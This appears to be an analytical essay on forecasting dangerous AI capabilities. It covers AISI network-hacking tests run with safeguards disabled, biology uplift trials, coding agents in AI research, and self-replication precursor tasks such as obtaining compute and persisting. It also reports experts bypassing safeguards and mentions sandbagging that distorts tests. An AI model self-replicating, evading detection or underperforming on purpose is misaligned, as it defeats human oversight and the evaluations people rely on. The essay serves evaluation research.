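The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no security team watching it, and that a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that limit help with hacking in public use. However, AISI thinks the models can probably do more than the test required, and that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different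 prompts.

Forecasts about attacks on hardened targets need to define "hardened" carefully. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical", its highest level, if the model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal. AISI considers its results evidence that both Astra models meet this criterion. But *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the company's tests of the model found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. These findings can both be true, because a network with good defences but no active defenders may count as hardened in one test and not in another. A forecast that models would defeat hardened targets in 2026 would therefore be correct by AISI's standard but not by Irregular's.

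### Order compared with timing

Models have learned to complete hacking tasks in broadly the expected order, although the forecast dates were wrong. AISI regards its networks as more complex than its self-contained tasks, and in the spring the best models solved nearly all of the longest self-contained tasks but failed many of their attempts on the networks. Other tests show a similar pattern. Mythos was the first model to complete every Cybench exercise, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. On CyScenarioBench, where a model must complete a whole operation, Mythos Preview scored only 29%, according to Epoch AI.

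The order of the three networks is weaker evidence than it looks, because AISI built Zero Energy after a model had completed The Last Ones, so no model could have solved Zero Energy first. A fair test would run the same models on all three networks and look for a model that solves Zero Energy but fails on an easier network. AISI plans to try other developers' models on Zero Energy, which would provide part of this test.

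Finer rankings were less accurate. Of the first two networks, models completed The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, before Cooling Tower, which has seven. Ranking the networks by number of steps would have predicted the opposite order. Steps vary in size, and attacking an industrial system may require knowledge that attacking an office network does not.

The time a hacking task takes people is also an imperfect guide to the order in which models learn to solve such tasks, as AISI acknowledges. GPT-5.5 solved almost all of AISI's longest tasks but scored only 71% on its expert-level exercises. The two figures may come from different exercises and token limits, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it suggests that length alone does not determine which tasks are hardest for a model.

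The nearest thing to task-level evidence comes from Irregular, which compared two OpenAI models on short challenges of three kinds.

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

Both models scored lowest on avoiding detection, so the order of difficulty held as far as we can tell from these scores, but the distances between skills changed. On a Rasch scale, a model that goes from 85% to 98% on one item has gained about 2.2 logits of ability. The same gain should take it from 51% to 90% on avoiding detection, but that score rose by only one percentage point.

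These are averages over many challenges, so there is another possible explanation. If half of the detection challenges were very easy and the other half far beyond both models, the average would stay near 50% even on a perfect scale. In either case, a forecaster who expected all hacking skills to improve together would have been badly wrong about this one. The error would matter in practice because Zero Energy had no security team to avoid, so AISI's result gives little indication of how the models would do against a company that is watching for intruders.

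Researchers could test the order much more thoroughly with existing data. ExploitBench scores models on 41 real flaws in one piece of browser software, and most of its full results are public. Epoch considered treating each flaw as a separate item but used the average. Researchers could use the separate results to check whether the flaws' order of difficulty differs between models.

### A jump or a faster trend

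Forecasts may have missed in spring 2026 because hacking ability made one unusual jump and then returned to its old pace, or because the pace itself had increased. These explanations soon lead to different forecasts. Suppose the best model in April is 7 months ahead of the old trend. After a single jump, the best model in December would still be 7 months ahead. If progress had instead doubled in speed from April, the best model in December would be 15 months ahead.

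AISI left the question open in its report on the spring models. The Frontier Model Forum described frontier AI capabilities as remaining on trend, citing Mythos's perfect score on Cybench and GPT-5.5's success on an AISI network. These examples can't settle the question because neither compares a model with a trend over time. Epoch and AISI made that comparison for the same two models and found both ahead of trend.

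Some evidence favours a single jump. In June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which it described as only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. The score on CyScenarioBench rose from 29% to 37%. However, only two months separate the models, so a modest gain is compatible with either reading.

Evidence since then makes it harder to believe there was only a single exception. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt on Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in every run it completed. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Thesis9 reports that AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts during the year and sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing.

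Hacking ability has therefore probably kept advancing faster than the trends of 2025 implied, but nobody has measured the new rate. AISI cannot say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, and its self-contained tasks are too easy to measure the Astra models' time horizon. With so few results, several separate jumps would look much like a steady, faster trend.

The choice between them matters for planning. If the best model had a time horizon of 12 hours in April 2026 and the old doubling time of 4.7 months resumed, the horizon would reach about 70 hours a year later. If it instead doubled every 3 months, it would reach 192 hours, or nearly five working weeks. To tell which doubling time is closer, testers need tasks that take experts weeks, and they need to time enough experts on them before those tasks also become too easy for the next models.

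## Biology, AI research and unsafe behaviour

Hacking ability is unusually easy to measure on a scale, because a model can attack a practice network by itself and a program can check whether the attack worked. Biological harm is harder to measure because it requires a person working in a laboratory. AI research includes planning and judgement that no program can score, and unsafe behaviour is not an ability.

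### What models know about biology

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of testing and covers models released up to October 2025. AISI compared models with experts who had PhDs or similar experience, so for several tests it is reasonable to say a model has acquired a skill when it reaches the experts' average score. For writing protocols (instructions for an experiment), a model has acquired the skill when its protocol is rated as one that could work. The best models passed these tests in the following order.

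| Biology or laboratory skill | When the best models acquired it |
|---|---|
| Answering open-ended questions better than experts | Early 2024 |
| Solving problems with an experiment better than experts | Mid-2024 |
| Writing protocols that could work | Late 2024 |
| Solving such problems from photographs better than experts | Mid-2025 |
| Designing a piece of DNA from start to finish | Not reliably by October 2025 |

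The question-answering tests would probably fit on a general scale, since they mostly measure knowledge that models gain from text. The order also looks sensible, but some of it may come from the criteria. Experts averaged 38% on the open-ended biology questions and 42%, 48% and 64% on three sets of questions with photographs. A model that scored 45% on everything would beat the experts on the open-ended questions and one photograph set, but not on the other two.

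### What people can do with a model's help

For biological weapons, the main concern is uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than with ordinary tools such as a search engine. On written tasks, the uplift is large. AISI found that the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with a model as for those with only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group succeeded, about 54% of the model group would. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models outperformed novices without them, and even experts, on questions relevant to biosecurity.

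Laboratory work gave a different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to work on five tasks that model virus production, using a harmless virus. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and leading models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

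The researchers chose the models for their scores on biology benchmarks. According to METR (2026), one of them, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet only four of the 77 participants who had access to models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who did not (6.6%).

Subject experts had expected 27%, and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had expected 12%. Chance could explain the superforecasters' error, since a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about one time in ten, but it could not explain the experts' error, because about 21 successes would be expected at a rate of 27%.

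The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. With so few successes, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also did better at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

The exception was the final step of assembling DNA, where the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. AISI had found a similar weakness when models tried to design DNA from start to finish. The models therefore stopped being helpful at a step that needed a skill they lacked. An ordered list of skills might show which parts of a project a model can't yet help with, though this one case is weak evidence.

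People also misjudged which tasks novices would find hard. The researchers expected growing cells to be difficult because it relies on hands-on technique, but 55% of the internet group and 69% of the group with models managed it. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were harder than expected.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas many benchmarks use questions written by experts. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows technique better than text does. People who used models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. In AISI's laboratory studies, people who used models more were more likely to succeed, but this may be because the most persistent people used the model more.

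These results apply to models from mid-2025, and later models may give more help. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, which someone working alone would have to obtain.

### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

A trial like this takes months, and developers release new models faster than that. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose estimating uplift from benchmark scores instead. They define uplift as a ratio,

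U = performance with a model / performance without it

and suggest predicting it with a weighted sum,

U = β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

where each BM is a benchmark score and each β is a weight estimated from earlier trials. For biology, the benchmarks might include graduate-level exams and tests of following instructions. A developer would use the formula for minor updates and run a new trial if the predicted uplift passed a set threshold.

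Nobody has yet tested this proposal, and there is little data to fit it with. The review of earlier studies by Vaccaro and colleagues contains nine numerical uplift ratios from four kinds of task, and only four of the ratios are for the same kind, drafting plans to acquire biological weapons. A formula with three benchmarks and a constant could fit any four numbers perfectly even if it had no ability to predict new ones.

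Some of these ratios rise with general ability. On a test of reconstructing a virus, Anthropic reported ratios of 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. But results vary between studies. For drafting acquisition plans, Anthropic reported an uplift of 2.1 when it released Sonnet 3.7. In a later study, the uplift was 1.5 for Sonnet 3.7 and 2.5 for Opus 4. The two results for Sonnet 3.7 differ by 0.6, which is more than half the 1.0 difference between the two models in the later study.

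A weighted sum also stops working when models reach the maximum score on the benchmarks. Suppose there is one benchmark and the fitted formula is U = 1 + 2 × score. It predicts an uplift of 2.6 for a model that scores 80% and 3 for one that scores 100%. Every later model that scores 100% would also get 3, however much more it helped people.

The harder problem is that researchers can't ethically run trials of the harmful task itself, so they use harmless substitutes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking that a substitute predicts results on similar tasks with an R² above 0.25, which would still leave up to three-quarters of the variation unexplained. A poor substitute could mislead researchers badly. For example, a formula fitted to written protocols would probably have predicted far more success than Hong and colleagues observed in the laboratory.

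### AI research

Models can do much of the work of AI research without a person, so researchers can measure their success at it more directly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents speed up the company's own research and where their performance is uneven. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed a task without human help.

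| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These two groups of tasks fit a Rasch scale quite well. The longer tasks were harder in both months, and the agents gained about 1.0 point on the shorter tasks and 1.3 on the longer ones.

Differences between kinds of work were much larger. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. This gap of 2.4 points in log-odds equals more than a year of progress at the March-to-October rate.

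Doubling the length of a task made it about 0.7 points harder in March and 0.5 in October. Length alone would explain the 2.4-point gap only if the serving tasks took people roughly 10 to 40 times as long as the monitoring tasks. Length may account for part of the gap, but a forecaster who knew only how long each task takes would probably put many tasks in the wrong order.

Researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, so changes in the success rate over time can reflect changes in the tasks, a problem that benchmarks avoid. The rate will understate progress if researchers delegate harder work as agents improve, and overstate it if they learn which tasks suit agents. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI warned such changes could have affected the figures.

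Whether a model counts as having acquired a skill also depends on how much human help the test allows. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in earlier OpenAI figures, people had stepped in at least once on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An agent that needs one correction can save a researcher most of a day, but it would fail a test that requires it to work alone.

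The skills that agents acquire last may matter most for the pace of research. If agents did half of the work instantly and people did the rest, research would at most double in speed, whereas it could go ten times as fast if agents did nine-tenths. Help Net Security notes that agents rarely did high-level planning, so planning could be one of the last skills they acquire, but a scale built from coding tasks might not measure how close they are to acquiring it.

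Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

### Precursor tasks

If testers can't measure a dangerous capability well, they can look for the skills it requires. AISI calls tests of such skills precursors. They consist of tasks that a model performs, not changes inside it, but they too are useful as warnings only if models pass them long before gaining the capability and false alarms are rare.

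One of AISI's examples is self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers without human help. A model would need to obtain money and computing power, copy itself to the new machines and keep running there. AISI tests simplified versions of these stages. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the tests, while two models from 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time.

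In mid-2025, the five best models did better at obtaining money and computing power than at the later stages. This fits the idea that upstream skills come first, but results from one moment don't show when each model learned each skill. The order could also change. A model needs money before it can rent a computer, but it can learn to keep a program running without being good at obtaining money. Training in computer administration could therefore improve the later skill first.

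The order is clearer in biology, where AISI found that models could retrieve the DNA sequences for a design before they could reliably put together a whole design. A model that doesn't already know the sequences must retrieve them to complete the design, so this order is more likely to hold for new models.

An average across precursor tasks can still be misleading. Suppose a capability has four stages, and a model's success at each is independent of the others. If the model succeeds 60% of the time at every stage, it completes all four in 13% of attempts. If it succeeds 90% of the time at two stages and 30% at the other two, the average is still 60%, but it completes all four in only 7% of attempts. A single improvement that raised both weak stages to 90% would lift the overall rate to 66%. Testers therefore need to track the weakest stages separately.

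### Propensity and ability

Suppose a model can write a convincing threatening letter every time it tries, but does so for only 2% of the users who ask. Its ability is 100%, but its propensity, or how often it does so when asked, is 2%.

Developers nearly always want more ability, so it usually rises from one model to the next. They can train a propensity, such as the tendency to refuse requests, in either direction, and they often want to avoid both extremes because a model is useless if it refuses everything and unsafe if it refuses nothing. A propensity can therefore rise in one model and fall in the next, which leaves no lasting acquisition point to forecast.

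AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, with how well the models resisted attempts to make them misbehave. GPQA scores explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to the effort developers put into them. It also found that some methods that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate, so training can improve an ability while worsening a propensity.

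Vaccaro and colleagues point out that some safety scores rise with general ability. For example, a model may answer more truthfully because it knows more. Such scores are easier to forecast, but they partly measure ability.

### Three dimensions of safety

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions. They counted the response each benchmark rewards as correct, and estimated an ability for each model on each benchmark. For the 134 models with complete data, they looked for dimensions that could explain these eight abilities.

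One dimension explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers interpreted the three as follows:

- *Refusal strictness* is the tendency to refuse requests, whether harmful or harmless.
- *Truthfulness* was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01).
- *Contextual harm* comes from two other benchmarks of harmful requests, one of them about health, and had a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

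It was unclear whether two or three dimensions fit the data better, and the dimensions' names are only interpretations. But one dimension was plainly too few, partly because some benchmarks reward opposite behaviour. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward models for refusing harmful requests, and models' abilities on the two had a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful, and its correlations with the other two were between −0.67 and −0.77.

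Questions about harmful requests and questions about harmless ones cannot form a single Guttman scale, because a model that becomes stricter starts to pass the questions about harmful requests and fail the questions about harmless ones.

It also makes an average score hard to interpret. Suppose a model scores 70% on each of these three benchmarks. After its developer makes it stricter, it scores 85% on the two that reward refusal and 50% on the third. The average rises from 70% to 73%, although the model now refuses half of the harmless requests.

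Even within one benchmark, the questions may not have a fixed order of difficulty. The Rasch model was rejected on all eight benchmarks, and the discriminations within each differed by a factor of about ten. For many pairs of questions, which one is harder could therefore depend on the language model's ability.

### Cheaper safety tests

Although item response theory can't put safe behaviours in a lasting order, it can make them cheaper to measure. The amount that a question reveals about a model is

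information = a² × P × (1 − P)

where a is the question's discrimination and P is the model's chance of passing it. At a given discrimination, a question that the model passes half the time is about five times as informative as one it passes 95% of the time. An adaptive test, like the one Truong and colleagues used, picks the most informative question after each answer.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptively chosen questions could closely reproduce the ranking of models on several full benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. They also made three fixed tests of 25 questions, one for each dimension. Careful selection helped most with truthfulness, where the rank correlation was 0.83, compared with 0.67 for random questions. For refusal strictness, random questions did nearly as well as selected ones (0.90 compared with 0.94).

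Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues found in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) that adaptive testing cut costs by at least 80% on benchmarks where it could closely match the full ranking, and by up to 99.7% on one of them, AIR-Bench 2024. A fixed set of questions that testers can reuse for every model cut costs by up to 99.0% on the same benchmark.

With tests this short, a developer could measure propensities at many checkpoints and see when a change in training made them worse. But a short test can only reproduce the result of the full benchmark, which may be a poor guide to what a model does in ordinary use. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, can also distort any such scale, because a model that holds back evenly on every question looks like one with lower ability.

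### Tools, users and safeguards

The next danger may not come from the next skill a model acquires, because tools can add abilities without changing the model. AISI found that in late 2024 the best software for running models as agents raised success on a programming benchmark by almost 40% over the best model with a basic set-up. A forecast based on the basic set-up would have given too late a date for those abilities.

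The danger also depends on the user's expertise, since an expert can notice and correct a mistake that would stop a novice. A model could therefore give dangerous help to a trained biologist long before it made much difference to the novices in the laboratory trial.

Safeguards can delay misuse of a skill that a model already has. AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, but the effort varied widely. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past one system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a system released six months later. Safeguards against other kinds of misuse were often much weaker. Users can remove the safeguards from openly released models, which were four to eight months behind the best closed models in general capability.

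Differences in safeguards can reverse the order in which skills become dangerous. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous biology skill in January and another dangerous skill in April, but its safeguards block only the biology skill. People could misuse the other skill from April. They could not easily misuse the biology skill until open models gained it, four to eight months after the closed model did, between May and September.

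A forecaster who correctly predicted that the model would acquire the biology skill first would still be wrong about which danger arrived first. A forecast of the danger would have to specify the tools, the users and the safeguards as well as the skill. For example, a forecaster could predict when novices using an open model will complete the three core laboratory tasks at twice the rate of novices with only the internet, and another trial could test that prediction.
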